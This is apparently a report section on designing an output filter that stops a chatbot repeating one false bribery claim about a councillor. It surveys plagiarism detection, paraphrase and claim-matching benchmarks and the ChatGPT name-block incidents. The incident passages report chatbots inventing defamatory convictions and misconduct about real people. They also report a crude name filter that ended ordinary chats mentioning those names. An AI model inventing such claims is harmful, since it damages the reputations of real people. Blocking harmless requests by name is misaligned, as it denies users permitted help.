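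Some evidence suggests that training on different kinds of rewording helps. Wahle trained language models to recognise specific types of change, such as new vocabulary or new sentence structure. On plagiarism from Wikipedia, the trained models were right 89.6% of the time, compared with 78.4% for people. On scientific papers, the figures were 66.5% and 55.7%. These accuracies combine misses and false alarms, so they don't give a miss rate. But the results on scientific papers suggest that people can't be relied on to recognise deep rewording of technical prose either.

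### Finding sources among 100,000 articles

The organisers, Bevendorff and colleagues, thought the 2025 test was unrealistic because it inserted copied paragraphs into finished articles, and too easy because simple embedding comparisons could find them. Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues therefore had language models write whole new articles from two to four real ones (*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, 2026). For each of 200 such articles, the software had to find the sources in a collection of 100,000.

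A model merged two articles into a new one, then merged the result with a third, and sometimes merged that result with a fourth. The software returned a ranked list of possible sources for each fake article. Recall in the top ten is the share of a fake article's true sources that appear in the first ten entries, averaged over all the fake articles.

| Method | Recall in top 10 | Recall in top 100 |
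|---|---|---|
| Matching numbers only | 0.170 | 0.220 |
| Linq embeddings | 0.445 | 0.726 |
| BM25 | 0.577 | 0.782 |
| Team ENGsTF: BM25, embeddings and a second-stage model | 0.671 | 0.840 |
| Team JLP: BM25 and embeddings, sentence by sentence | 0.854 | 0.963 |

BM25 is a decades-old formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. It beat Linq, the best method of the year before, even though the articles had been through one or more rounds of rewriting. What makes it much better than a plain count of shared words is that it gives rare words more weight. For a word that appears in n of N documents, the weight is close to

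ln(N / n)

In a collection of 100,000 articles, a technical term found in 20 of them has a weight of about 8.5, while a word found in half of them has a weight of 0.7. One shared technical term therefore counts for as much as a dozen common words.

Such terms tend to survive because they have no good substitutes. A model can replace "shows" with "demonstrates", but replacing "Bose–Einstein condensate" would probably change what the sentence is about. An article in physics or computer science contains many of these terms, and a few that survive may be enough to identify the source. The organisers noticed that models rarely change numbers either, since they treat them as facts. Searching by numbers alone put only 17% of the sources in the top ten, though, perhaps because many articles contain the same ones.

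Team JLP won by searching for each sentence of the fake article twice, once with BM25 and once with embeddings. Its software gave articles points for their positions in both rankings and added up the points over all sentences. Searching with single sentences worked better than searching with groups of up to ten or the whole document. The team also adjusted its settings using 200 practice articles it had made, which other teams with similar methods had not done.

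A more elaborate second stage did not always improve recall. Team ENGsTF added a model that reads part of the fake article and part of a candidate source together, as an entailment model does. Ranking by that model's scores alone lowered recall in the top ten from 0.648 to 0.565, while combining them with the search scores raised it to 0.671. The model could read only short passages, so it may have given too much weight to one good match and too little to the many weaker ones elsewhere in the article.

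#### Sources that fade with each rewrite

Many systems found the last of three source articles but missed both of the articles that the model had merged first, which had been through an extra round of rewriting. This fits with recall falling as rewording deepens, but the last article also tends to contribute more to the final text, and the test can't separate the two effects. Team JLP's software mostly avoided the problem, so the earlier sources had still left detectable traces.

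The organisers had also chosen the 200 articles partly for such traces. They started with 1,000 attempts and used language models to select coherent articles whose sources were neither obvious nor impossible to find. A second collection, of 543 articles that a model wrote in one step, was not filtered this way. In the corrected results for this collection, BM25 and Linq had almost the same recall in the top ten (0.550 and 0.533), but Linq had higher recall in the top 100 (0.789 against 0.734). The advantage of plain words over embeddings therefore depends on the texts. The best documented system used BM25 on one paragraph at a time and had a recall of 0.775 in the top ten. The organisers could not run Team JLP's winning system on this collection because the team had not submitted its code.

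In the main test, every system failed completely on one article. It was about digital health tools and mental well-being, while its supposed sources covered making videos from stories and a type of image-recognition model. The organisers found no obvious connection between the article and these sources. The model seems to have made up the whole article, so there was nothing for a detector to find. Some misses at the deepest level of rewriting are errors in the answer key.

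### From copied passages to a false claim

That article points to a basic difference between plagiarism, which depends on where a passage came from, and the Voss problem, which depends on whether an answer's meaning matches the target claim. If a plagiarist copies a sentence and inserts "never", it is still a copy, and PAN's software is right to mark it. A filter that marked the target claim with "never" inserted would block a correct answer. PAN's figures can therefore measure how well a method finds related wording, but not how well it tells a claim from its denial.

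Length is another difference. If each distinctive term in a passage has a 20% chance of surviving a rewrite, independently of the others, a passage with 20 such terms will keep at least one 99% of the time, but a sentence with three will do so 49% of the time. Team JLP could search single sentences successfully because it added up evidence from a whole article. If a long biography contains one sentence about Voss's supposed conviction, the surrounding sentences provide no further evidence of the claim.

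The councillor's name nearly always survives when the Voss claim is reworded, but every truthful answer about Voss contains it too. A rare technical term, by contrast, helps a plagiarism detector because few articles other than the source contain it. The words that separate the true story about Voss from the false one are ordinary ones such as "convicted", "testified" and "never", which are less likely to survive a rewording than the words that identify the subject. BM25's success is therefore little evidence that a filter can use shared words to choose which answers to block.

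In some ways, though, the filter's task is easier. PAN's detectors must handle copies of thousands of different texts, while an operator can tune a filter to a single claim and collect the chatbot's own false answers as examples. Team JLP's practice articles suggest that such tuning is worth the effort. The wording in ordinary use is also likely to vary less than PAN's. Nobody tells the chatbot to avoid the usual words for a bribery conviction, so many of its false answers will contain them. A filter's average recall could therefore be well above that of the PAN systems, even if its recall on the deepest rewordings is not.

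The 2026 figures need the most caution, because the software only had to rank possible sources, which is easier than deciding whether each one is a source. Each fake article had about three sources on average, so at least seven entries in a typical top ten had to be wrong, but the score didn't penalize them. The software also never had to conclude that an article had no sources. Bevendorff and colleagues had planned to include authentic documents, for which the right answer would be an empty list, but all 200 articles in the main test were fakes. A filter has to decide whether each answer contains the false claim, and nearly all of them don't.

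High recall in a long list is better evidence about the first stage of a cascade. Team JLP's 96.3% recall in the top 100 is a strong first-stage result for a search through 100,000 articles.

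## Evidence from paraphrase recognition and fact-check matching

Paraphrase recognition is closer to the Voss problem than plagiarism detection is, because the task is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Claim matching, in which fact-checkers search for an existing fact-check that covers the claim in a new post, is even closer.

### Sentences with the same words and different meanings

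Early paraphrase programs could score well by counting shared words. The usual test was a collection of question pairs from Quora. In about 1,000 of those pairs, both questions had exactly the same words, and only 20% of these differed in meaning. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built a collection of 108,463 pairs in which counting shared words doesn't help. For example, "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" have the same words but describe trips in opposite directions.

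Software made such pairs by swapping words of the same kind within a sentence, such as two place names, and keeping the result if a language model rated it as natural English. On Wikipedia sentences, 88% of these swaps changed the meaning. To get pairs that kept the meaning, the researchers translated sentences into German and back. Five people then judged each pair.

BERT, a leading language model at the time, was trained on Quora question pairs and correctly classified over 90% of ordinary ones, but only 33% of the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a program that always answered "yes" would have done almost as well. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training raised BERT's accuracy on them to 85%. A model that ignored word order didn't improve with the same training, because it couldn't represent how the questions in a pair differed.

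Simple similarity scores still have this weakness. *Do LLMs Understand Context?* (Arumugam, Nallaretnam et al., 2026) gives an example from PAWS in which two sentences swap the winner and the loser. Seven common measures, including two small embedding models, scored the sentences as near-identical. The researchers' own method, which also breaks each sentence into statements of who did what to whom and compares those, scored the pair at 0.48, just below the threshold of 0.5. But on ordinary short sentences, its F1 was 6 to 7 points lower than one of the small embedding models', because short sentences yield few such statements.

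Small language models also do poorly on PAWS without special training. *Evaluating Compact LLMs for Zero-Shot Iberian Language Tasks on End-User Devices* (2025) reports a best average accuracy of 68% on versions of PAWS in languages including Spanish, Catalan and Galician, where always answering "no" would be right a little over half the time. The best models had 7 to 24 billion parameters, so these scores are a reason for caution about running a small judge on a phone or laptop, but weak evidence about the large judges an operator could use.

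### Which pairs still cause errors

A good score on one collection of sentence pairs may not carry over to others. Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024), in *PARAPHRASUS*, tested two small models on ten collections. They trained XLM-R on PAWS, and they asked Llama 3 8B, a general-purpose language model, whether the two sentences in each pair mean the same, using three different wordings of the question. The table shows how often each model wrongly accepted pairs with different meanings, averaged over five collections, and how often it missed pairs in a set of 167 that certainly mean the same.

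| Model and question | Wrongly accepted | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama: are these "paraphrases"? | 9.3% | 9.0% |
| Llama: are these "expressing the same content"? | 1.6% | 35.3% |
| Llama: are these "semantically equivalent"? | 1.2% | 34.7% |
| Llama: are these "paraphrases"?, with four examples from PAWS | 2.1% | 29.9% |
| XLM-R, trained on PAWS | 30.0% | 31.4% |

Changing the wording of the question trades false positives against misses, much as moving a threshold does. Replacing "paraphrases" with "semantically equivalent" cut false positives by almost 90% but nearly quadrupled misses. Adding examples had a similar effect. An operator who edits a judge's instructions to stop it blocking truthful mentions should therefore measure its recall again, even if the edit looks harmless.

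XLM-R correctly classified 85% of PAWS pairs in seven languages, while Llama correctly classified only 55 to 67%, depending on the question and the examples. But XLM-R was far worse at rejecting ordinary pairs with different meanings. In one collection, it accepted 47% of pairs that people had rated as at most moderately similar. Michail and colleagues suspected that XLM-R had learned patterns from the artificial PAWS pairs that don't hold elsewhere, so they replaced some of the non-matching training pairs with random ones. Replacing a quarter lowered the average false positive rate from 30% to 27%, but replacing three quarters raised it to 69%. A model trained mostly on unrelated sentences apparently learns to accept anything on the same subject. An operator who trains a classifier for the Voss claim should therefore include many truthful mentions among its negative examples.

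Llama missed some very simple paraphrases. With all three questions, it failed to match "The girl was saddened by the disaster" with "The disaster saddened the girl", and "The boy looked up the answer" with "The boy looked the answer up". It also matched two contradictory sentences, one saying that the coming threat was not from sleeper cells and the other calling them the only significant threat. Llama 3 8B is old and small, and a current judge should have little trouble with a passive verb. Llama's failure is still a reason to include both "A jury convicted Voss" and "Voss was convicted by a jury" in a test set.

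People also find it hard to judge sentence pairs that are almost equivalent. The researchers selected 338 pairs that earlier raters had placed near the top of a similarity scale, and two people independently decided whether each was a true paraphrase. The two disagreed on 56 pairs and could not resolve 13 of those through discussion. Llama's lowest error rate on this set was 38%. Many such disagreements would not matter for filtering, because often one sentence only adds a detail to the other, and a filter should block stronger versions of the target claim too.

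Difficult pairs can also be generated automatically. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) converts a sentence into a diagram of who does what to whom, makes one change, and turns the diagram back into a sentence. The change may negate the sentence, swap roles, delete something, or substitute an opposite or a broader term. For example, "The snake bites the tiger" can become "The tiger bites the snake". "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent" means the same as the original, although it names the animals in the same order as the altered sentence. An entailment model discards results that don't clearly contradict the original. Two people checked a sample of 200 remaining pairs and agreed that the meaning had changed in nearly all of them.

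An operator could use the same method to produce thousands of variations on the Voss claim, but someone would have to relabel them, because a variation can differ in meaning from the original sentence and still assert the claim.

### Matching posts to fact-checks

Claim matching adds the messiness of real posts, which people copy, shorten, misspell and adapt to a local audience. Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *When Claims Evolve*, tested how well matching systems cope with six types of edit:

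- **Capitals:** correcting the capitalisation, or putting the whole post in capitals.
- **Typos:** adding spelling mistakes, abbreviations and slang, lightly or heavily.
- **Negation:** adding one negation or two.
- **Names:** replacing one name or all of them, for example with a nickname or a different university.
- **Rewriting:** having a language model reword the post, with few changes or many.
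- **Dialect:** putting the post into African American English, Nigerian Pidgin, Singlish or Jamaican Patois.

GPT-4o made all the edits except the changes in capitalization. It wrote up to five versions of each post. In a second request, GPT-4o checked whether each version kept the main claim, still fitted the fact-check and sounded like a real post. The researchers discarded versions that failed.

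Three of the researchers checked a sample of 60 edited posts, half of which GPT-4o had accepted. They agreed with every acceptance, but GPT-4o had accepted only about 56% of the versions they considered valid. This published recall figure depends on the sample, which deliberately contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected versions. More worryingly, it implies that about 24 of the 30 rejected versions were valid. If GPT-4o tended to reject the more unusual wordings, the test left out some of the hardest cases, and the results below are too favourable.

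The edited posts came from two collections. In CheckThat22, the systems had to match 202 test posts with 14,231 short statements of fact-checked claims, averaging about 19 words. FactCheckTweet has 537 test posts and 59,951 full fact-check articles, averaging 682 words. CheckThat22 is the better comparison for Voss, since a target claim is also a short statement.

The researchers tested 12 systems. One was BM25, the word-based ranking formula that did well in the plagiarism tests. Nine were embedding models, and the other two were versions of two of those models with extra training on fact-checks.

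Each system ranked the fact-checks by how well they matched the post. If a post has one correct fact-check, it scores 1 when that fact-check comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, 1/3 when it comes third, and so on, with 0 if it isn't in the top 20. The average over all posts is the mean average precision, or MAP, given here on a scale of 0 to 100. MAP falls when correct matches drop in rank as well as when they are lost, so a fall in MAP isn't the same as a fall in recall. A 10-point drop could mean that a tenth of the posts lost a first-place match, or that the match slipped from first to second for a fifth of them.

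The table shows the change in MAP on CheckThat22 for four of the systems.

| Edit | BM25 | all-mpnet-base-v2 | sentence-t5-large | SFR-Embedding-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All capitals | 0.0 | 0.0 | −9.9 | −0.6 |
| Heavy typos | −15.0 | −8.4 | −5.4 | −0.5 |
| One negation | +0.5 | +0.2 | −27.2 | −1.2 |
| Two negations | −2.6 | −4.2 | −14.7 | −2.9 |
| All names replaced | −12.4 | −9.8 | −5.4 | −1.1 |
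| Heavy rewriting | −0.2 | +1.8 | +1.7 | +0.7 |
| African American English | −9.2 | −3.8 | +0.8 | −1.9 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | −5.0 | −8.5 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| Singlish | −1.6 | −1.3 | +2.0 | −2.2 |
| Jamaican Patois | −6.7 | −7.5 | −3.4 | −0.9 |

Changes of a point or two mean little, because only 110 to 202 posts had a valid version of each edit, but the systems clearly differ. SFR-Embedding-Mistral and NV-Embed-v2, a similar model, never lost more than 3 points. Both have about 7 billion parameters, compared with 110 million for all-mpnet-base-v2, so this robustness takes much more computation.

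#### Rewriting by a language model

The rewriting results are the most encouraging for an output filter, because a chatbot's false answers are also written by a language model. On CheckThat22, no system lost more than 1.7 points on rewritten posts, and one gained 5.3. Magomere and colleagues suggest that rewriting helps in the same way as rephrasing a clumsy search query. A chatbot is also less likely than a social media user to misspell words or write entirely in capitals, so several of the most damaging edits should be rare in its answers.

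However, the figures show only the change from the original post, which was already a rewording of the fact-checked claim. Before any edits, all-mpnet-base-v2 had a MAP of about 76, so it failed to put the right fact-check first for many posts. NV-Embed-v2 started at about 97.

Long texts were harder to match. On FactCheckTweet, all-mpnet-base-v2 lost between 6 and 9 points after rewriting, while SFR-Embedding-Mistral lost less than one. A filter should therefore compare an answer with a short statement of the target claim rather than with a whole article refuting it.

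#### Replacing names

Replacing every name in a post hurt matching more than heavily rewriting the post, though it changed fewer words. On a 0-to-100 measure of word overlap with the originals, posts with every name replaced scored 87.5 and heavily rewritten posts scored 41.5. Names are usually the most distinctive words in a claim, so replacing them hurts BM25 in particular. On FactCheckTweet, this edit lowered BM25's score by 19 points and even NV-Embed-v2's by 13.

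Only some of these replacements preserve the original claim. If an answer calls Voss "the member for Harbour Ward", the filter should still catch it. But one of the study's examples changes "a Harvard study" to "an Oxford study". The equivalent change here would be "Dana Hale was convicted of taking bribes", which a filter should not match because it is about somebody else and may be true. Part of the loss therefore comes from correctly rejecting different claims rather than failing to recognize the same one.

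#### Negation

In their negation results, Magomere and colleagues count a negated post as a match because the same fact-check is useful for judging it. An output filter has to let denials pass, so a system that ranks a claim and its denial equally high would be bad at deciding what to block, even though it is good at claim matching.

By that standard, the 27-point fall for sentence-t5-large is promising. The researchers suggest that it comes from the model's training, which included pairs of contradictory sentences as examples of texts that should not be close together. A single negation hardly affected BM25 and SFR-Embedding-Mistral, so they would be poor at distinguishing "Voss was never convicted" from the target claim. That is acceptable in the search stage of a cascade if a later stage handles denials.

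However, sensitivity to negation lowers recall. A double negation such as "It is not true that Voss was not convicted of taking bribes" asserts the claim, but sentence-t5-large lost 15 points on edits of this kind. It seems to respond more to the presence of negation than to the meaning of the whole sentence.

#### What a second stage recovers

In a further test, a model that needs more compute re-ranked each system's top 50 fact-checks. This reranker processes the post and a fact-check together, as an entailment model does. The researchers compared seven rerankers on unedited posts. GPT-4o had the highest MAP, 91.9, but bge-reranker-v2-gemma scored 91.8 and is much smaller, so they used it.

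Reranking recovered much of what weak systems lost when posts were edited. With light typos, it reduced the gap between BM25's scores on edited and original posts from 15 points to 3.5. It helped little with missing names on FactCheckTweet, where BM25's gap stayed at 19 points. A reranker can't restore a fact-check that the search left out of the top 50, and the same edits may also make the reranker less accurate.

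For the strongest systems, reranking sometimes widened the gap. With one negation, the gap for SFR-Embedding-Mistral on CheckThat22 grew from 1 point to 6, and the gap for NV-Embed-v2 grew to almost 8. The reranker apparently responded to a "not" that had barely affected the embeddings. This is an error in claim matching, but a filter's second stage should respond to negation. Most negated posts must still have had their fact-check near the top, though, so the reranker was far from treating a denial as a different claim. An operator would need a model trained or instructed to separate a claim from its denial.

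#### Remedies for weak embedding models

Magomere and colleagues then tried three ways to improve search with all-mpnet-base-v2. They trained the model on 1,195 posts paired with their correct fact-checks. They also trained it to give a post and its edited versions nearly the same embedding, using about 71,000 pairs that GPT-4o had helped to create. The third method, claim normalisation, uses GPT-4o to rewrite each post as a plain statement of its claim before the search begins, without changing the embedding model.

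The table gives MAP on edited CheckThat22 posts and, in the last column, on 721 messages from another source.

| System | Typos | Names replaced | Nigerian Pidgin | New messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2, no remedy | 68 | 66 | 65 | 53 |
| Trained on edited pairs | 73 | 77 | 80 | 54 |
| Trained on fact-checks | 77 | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Claim normalisation | 78 | 75 | 73 | 58 |
| Trained on fact-checks, with normalisation | 89 | 87 | 86 | 62 |
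| All three | 88 | 89 | 87 | 62 |
| NV-Embed-v2, no remedy | 98 | 97 | 96 | 64 |

Combining remedies worked much better than any one alone, although adding training on edited pairs to the other two made little difference. An operator could use the same methods for Voss by training an embedding model on the chatbot's own false answers and reducing each draft to a list of plain statements before checking it. Normalisation needs a fallback, because GPT-4o refused to process two posts containing sensitive political or religious statements. A filter that treated such a refusal as "no match" would release the answer unchecked.

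The last column shows that scores on familiar data can overstate how well a system handles new messages. The new messages came mainly from fact-checkers' WhatsApp tip lines, covered different topics and averaged 150 words. Even NV-Embed-v2's score fell to 64, and it ranked a correct fact-check first for only about 55% of the messages, although there were just 1,261 fact-checks to search. Detecting one known claim is easier than choosing among many, but message length still matters because a chatbot may also bury the Voss claim in a long answer.

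### Recall across languages and dialects

Magomere and colleagues tested only in English. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that covered many languages. For each social media post, the software had to return ten fact-checked claims, and it succeeded if at least one of them matched. This measure is closer to recall than MAP is, because a match in tenth place counts as much as one in first.

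In the main track, the post and the claims were in the same language. In the cross-language track, the software searched claims in all languages. The table compares the winning system, from the team PINGAN AI, with E5-Large, a multilingual embedding model that the organisers used without extra training.

| Language | Claims to search | E5-Large | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 145,287 | 81.8% | 91.6% |
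| Portuguese | 32,598 | 80.8% | 92.6% |
| Spanish | 25,440 | 85.6% | 97.4% |
| Arabic | 21,153 | 91.6% | 98.6% |
| Turkish | 12,536 | 87.8% | 94.8% |
| Polish | 8,796 | 79.8% | 92.6% |
| German | 7,485 | 87.2% | 95.8% |
| French | 6,316 | 85.4% | 97.2% |
| Malay | 686 | 86.0% | 100% |
| Thai | 583 | 92.9% | 99.5% |
| Cross-language track | 272,447 | 63.7% | 85.9% |

For Malay and Thai, the software had fewer than 700 claims each to choose from, compared with 145,000 for English, so there were far fewer wrong claims it could pick. Its near-perfect scores in Malay and Thai therefore don't show that it handles those languages better than English.

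Turkish and Polish were surprise languages, with no examples in the training data. Peng and colleagues conclude from the generally lower scores that unseen languages remain a big challenge. The table only partly supports this. The winner beat E5-Large by 7 points in Turkish and 13 in Polish, similar to its lead in the other languages. Polish was already E5-Large's weakest language, so the Polish posts may simply have been harder to match. But other systems did do worse relative to E5-Large. The team UPC-HLE, for example, beat it clearly in French and German but scored 9 points below it in Turkish. An operator who trains a filter on English and Spanish answers can't assume that it will improve in Turkish, and should check that it hasn't become worse.

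The drop to 86% in the cross-language track probably understates how hard it is to match claims across languages. By the organisers' count, about 36% of the matching pairs in that test were in the same language, included so that teams couldn't use a post's language as a clue. If the winner found 96% of those pairs, its average in the main track, it found only about 80% of the others. That estimate is rough and may be too low, because the organisers know that many correct matches are missing from the data, especially between languages, so some apparent failures may have been correct. Nearly half of all the pairs also combined a Hindi post with an English claim, so the result is weak evidence about pairs such as Polish and Thai.

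An operator targeting a single claim can avoid much of this loss by storing a good translation of the claim in every language the chatbot uses. The filter can then compare a Spanish answer with a Spanish statement about Voss instead of an English one. Translating one sentence into 50 languages takes little work, whereas fact-checkers would have to translate hundreds of thousands of sentences.

An operator could instead translate every answer into English first. In the competition, this made little difference. The team TIFIN India translated everything and succeeded on 93.8% of posts in the main track and 81.0% in the cross-language track. RACAI used a multilingual model on the original texts and succeeded on 93.8% and 82.5%. Using both the original and a translation helped one team in the main track but often hurt it in the cross-language track, so an operator should test that combination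 before relying on it.

Training material is unevenly spread across languages. CheckThat!, an annual competition in automated fact-checking, included claim normalisation in 2025. According to *Reasoning-Guided Claim Normalization for Noisy Multilingual Social Media Posts* (2025), the data covered 20 languages and 26,399 posts, but more than half of the posts were in English and only 252 were in Tamil. Seven languages, including Korean, Dutch and Bengali, had test posts but no training posts.

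The 2026 competition has no task that matches posts to fact-checks. The nearest task, described in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026), requires software to find the scientific paper behind a vague remark in English, German or French, such as "Stanford study shows that vaccines don't work". This resembles recognising Voss from a description, since the post never names the paper.

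Dialects have received less attention than languages. Magomere and colleagues tested four, which lowered SFR-Embedding-Mistral's score on CheckThat22 by at most 2 points. On Jamaican Patois, however, the small model all-MiniLM-L12-v2 lost 10 points on CheckThat22 and 15 on FactCheckTweet. GPT-4o wrote all the dialect versions, and it may produce a tidier or more stereotyped dialect than people use. This matters less for an output filter than for fact-checkers, because a chatbot's Patois also comes from a language model. The operator should still ask the chatbot about Voss in each dialect its users write in, and have native speakers label the answers.

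## When the words appear but the claim is not made: the cost to truthful mentions

Catching more rewordings does Voss little good if the filter also blocks answers that would clear Voss's name. When someone asks a chatbot whether the councillor was convicted of taking bribes, a clear answer will probably repeat most of the words in the target claim.

### Using a statement and mentioning it

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Bananas have a peel", which uses the word "bananas", and "'Bananas' has 7 letters", which mentions it. Whole sentences can also be used or mentioned. A chatbot can use the sentence "Voss was convicted of taking bribes" to make that claim, or mention that the sentence appeared on a gossip site.

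For a filter, truthful mentions have to include more than what philosophers call mentions. "Voss was never convicted of taking bribes" quotes nobody and uses every word in its normal sense, yet it doesn't assert that she took bribes. The test is whether the text presents the claim as true. Quotation marks don't determine this, because "The verdict was clear: 'Mara Voss took bribes'" quotes an accusation and endorses it.

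Truthful mentions differ in where the reader finds the sign that the claim isn't being made.

| Kind | Example | What shows that the text doesn't assert the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | "No court has ever convicted Voss of taking bribes." | One word in the same sentence |
| Attributed quotation | "The paper withdrew its headline, 'Voss guilty of taking bribes', the same day." | The words around the quotation |
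| Correction | "Several websites list Voss among the councillors convicted of bribery. They are wrong." | The next sentence |
| Question | "Was it Voss whom the jury convicted of taking bribes?" | The answer that follows |
| Fiction | "The jury found Voss guilty of taking bribes, and the gallery fell silent." | The user's request for a story |
| True neighbour | "Voss's evidence helped to convict Dana Hale of taking bribes." | Who did what to whom |

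A filter that checks one sentence at a time could handle the denial and still block the correction. Fiction is harder, since every sentence of a story may read like a news report, and the request for a story may be several messages back. Letting all fiction through is also risky, because someone can copy a courtroom scene about a real councillor out of the chat, and the next reader won't know it was invented. An operator might refuse to write such scenes about living people, but that would be a separate policy and shouldn't count as a success or a failure in recognising the target claim.

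Attributed quotations matter most for people who are in the news because a chatbot produced a falsehood about them. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received 21 years in prison, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*. Fortune (2025) reported that Holmen complained to the authorities with the help of the privacy group Noyb. An accurate answer to "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" would now probably describe that complaint, and could hardly do so without mentioning the false murder claim.

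### Rumours, and corrections that begin with the falsehood

"Some say that Voss was convicted of taking bribes" is true if anyone says so. It doesn't entail the target claim, so a strict entailment rule would let it through. But a reader who trusts the chatbot will assume that it would have mentioned any good reason to doubt the rumour. The operator knows that the rumour is false, so the model judge's specification treats a rumour left open as an assertion.

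The source of a rumour affects how much the reader believes it. "An anonymous post claims that Voss was convicted" invites doubt, while "court records reportedly show that Voss was convicted" comes close to a plain assertion. Naming a source may not protect the operator legally either. LG München I's order forbade Google from both making and spreading the listed claims.

Blocking every sentence that begins with "some say" would also block many good corrections. From "Some say that Voss was convicted of taking bribes, but the court's records contain no such case", a reader learns what the rumour is and why it is wrong. The judge therefore has to evaluate the whole sentence before blocking it.

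Some corrections are worse because they state the false claim before denying it. "Voss was convicted of taking bribes. That, at least, is what several websites report, and it is false" is accurate as a whole, but its first sentence is the target claim. A phone notification might display only that sentence, and a filter that checks a streamed answer sentence by sentence would stop it there. An operator can avoid much of the problem by instructing the model to put the truth first: "Voss reported the bribery and testified at the trial. Websites that list Voss among the convicted are wrong." This version contains the same information, and readers who stop early still learn the truth.

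### The names that stopped ChatGPT

The best-known attempt to stop a chatbot from defaming particular people seems to have involved no analysis of meaning. It probably began with Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had worked at Note Printing Australia, a company linked to the country's central bank. ChatGPT falsely said he was among the people found guilty in a bribery case covering 1999 to 2004, as Fortune reported. Hood threatened to sue and gave OpenAI 28 days to act. According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), OpenAI agreed within that deadline, in April 2023, to filter out the false statements.

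Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, had a similar experience that spring. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, he describes a false answer about a sexual harassment complaint arising from a 2018 trip to Alaska with law students. The answer placed him on the Georgetown Law faculty and cited a Washington Post article. There was no complaint or trip, he had never taught at Georgetown, and the Post had never published such an article. Turley did not sue, and says OpenAI never contacted him.

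In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT showed an error message and ended the chat whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same error for Turley and for Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor who studies internet governance. Other users reported it for the television presenter David Faber, the Italian data protection expert Guido Scorza, and Hood.

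Ars Technica describes the cause as a hard-coded filter on the model's output, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 855* describes blocked prompts. Typing a name into ChatGPT makes it hard to tell which is right, because an answer about a person usually repeats the name. But The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) reported that ChatGPT got partway through answering "Who is David Mayer?" and then erased what it had written, which fits a filter that checked the answer as it streamed.

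The blocks affected more people than the six on the list. Hundreds or thousands of people may be called David Mayer, and Ars Technica noted that a teacher with a pupil of that name couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. One David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester, had already been harmed by cruder name matching because a Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had used the name as an alias. The professor's family told The New York Times, in *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024), that this had disrupted his travel and frozen his payments until his death in 2023. Nobody outside OpenAI has established which David Mayer, if any, the block was about.

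The blocks did not apply to OpenAI's API, so they did not cover products that other companies built with the models through it. Turley notes that Microsoft's Bing, which ran on GPT-4, repeated the harassment story when The Washington Post looked into it in 2023.

#### What OpenAI said, and what remains a guess

At first, OpenAI said only that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. OpenAI removed that block within days, but the other names still produced errors, as The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported.

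That did not explain the other blocks. Ars Technica traced the filter to the agreement with Hood and inferred that most of the other names were blocked because of similar complaints. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* objected that this was the same speculation as everyone else's. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, replied in the comments that the origin of the filter was known and that OpenAI had not disputed his reporting.

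Edwards's explanation fits Hood well. OpenAI had promised to filter out the statements, and a Techdirt reader noticed the block on Hood's name about a month after the threat to sue. The explanation fits the whole list less well. Zittrain's name was blocked although he had neither complained nor asked for removal, while the name of Mark Walters, a radio host who sued OpenAI over a false claim, was not. Scorza had publicly explained how to use European data protection law to have ChatGPT's information about a person deleted, so the block on his name may have followed a deletion request. A company's failure to dispute an article is also weak evidence that the article is right.

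OpenAI now has a formal procedure for people to report inaccurate information about themselves. Its help page, *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, asks for links to the chats in question and supporting evidence. The company weighs each request against freedom of expression and the public interest. It says it can't investigate disputed facts independently, but a court decision showing the information to be wrong may count in favour of removal. The *Europe privacy policy* (2026) adds that the response to a correction request also depends on "the technical capabilities of our models". The help page doesn't explain how OpenAI suppresses the information once it grants a request, and it doesn't mention the names from 2024.

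A name block for Voss would be hard to justify under the procedure's own criteria. One criterion is whether information helps users judge how someone has acted in a public role. The false claim of a conviction should be suppressed, but the true account of Voss reporting bribery as a councillor meets that criterion.

### What a name block catches

A name block takes almost no compute to run, needs no examples, and catches every wording that contains the name. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024), however, distinguishes rudimentary filters, which look for an exact match with the full name, from filters that also capture other ways of referring to the person.

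The twelve texts about Voss show how much depends on that difference. The table counts how many of them a block would stop.

| The block reacts to | False answers stopped (of 8) | Truthful mentions stopped (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| "Mara Voss" in the answer | 3 | 1 |
| "Voss" in the answer | 5 | 4 |
| "Mara Voss" in the prompt or answer | 7 | 4 |
| "Voss" in the prompt or answer | 8 | 4 |

Only the broadest block, which refuses to discuss anyone called Voss, catches every wording of the false claim, including a bare "Yes". A stricter block is no better at separating false claims from truthful mentions, because a name doesn't indicate whether an answer is true.

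Software that recognises names by context instead of matching them exactly also makes mistakes. The *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), which describes a model that finds and removes personal information, warns that the model can miss uncommon names, initials and references that consist mostly of titles. It can also remove the names of public entities when the context is ambiguous. The model might therefore miss "Cllr M. V." but remove the name of a company called Voss.

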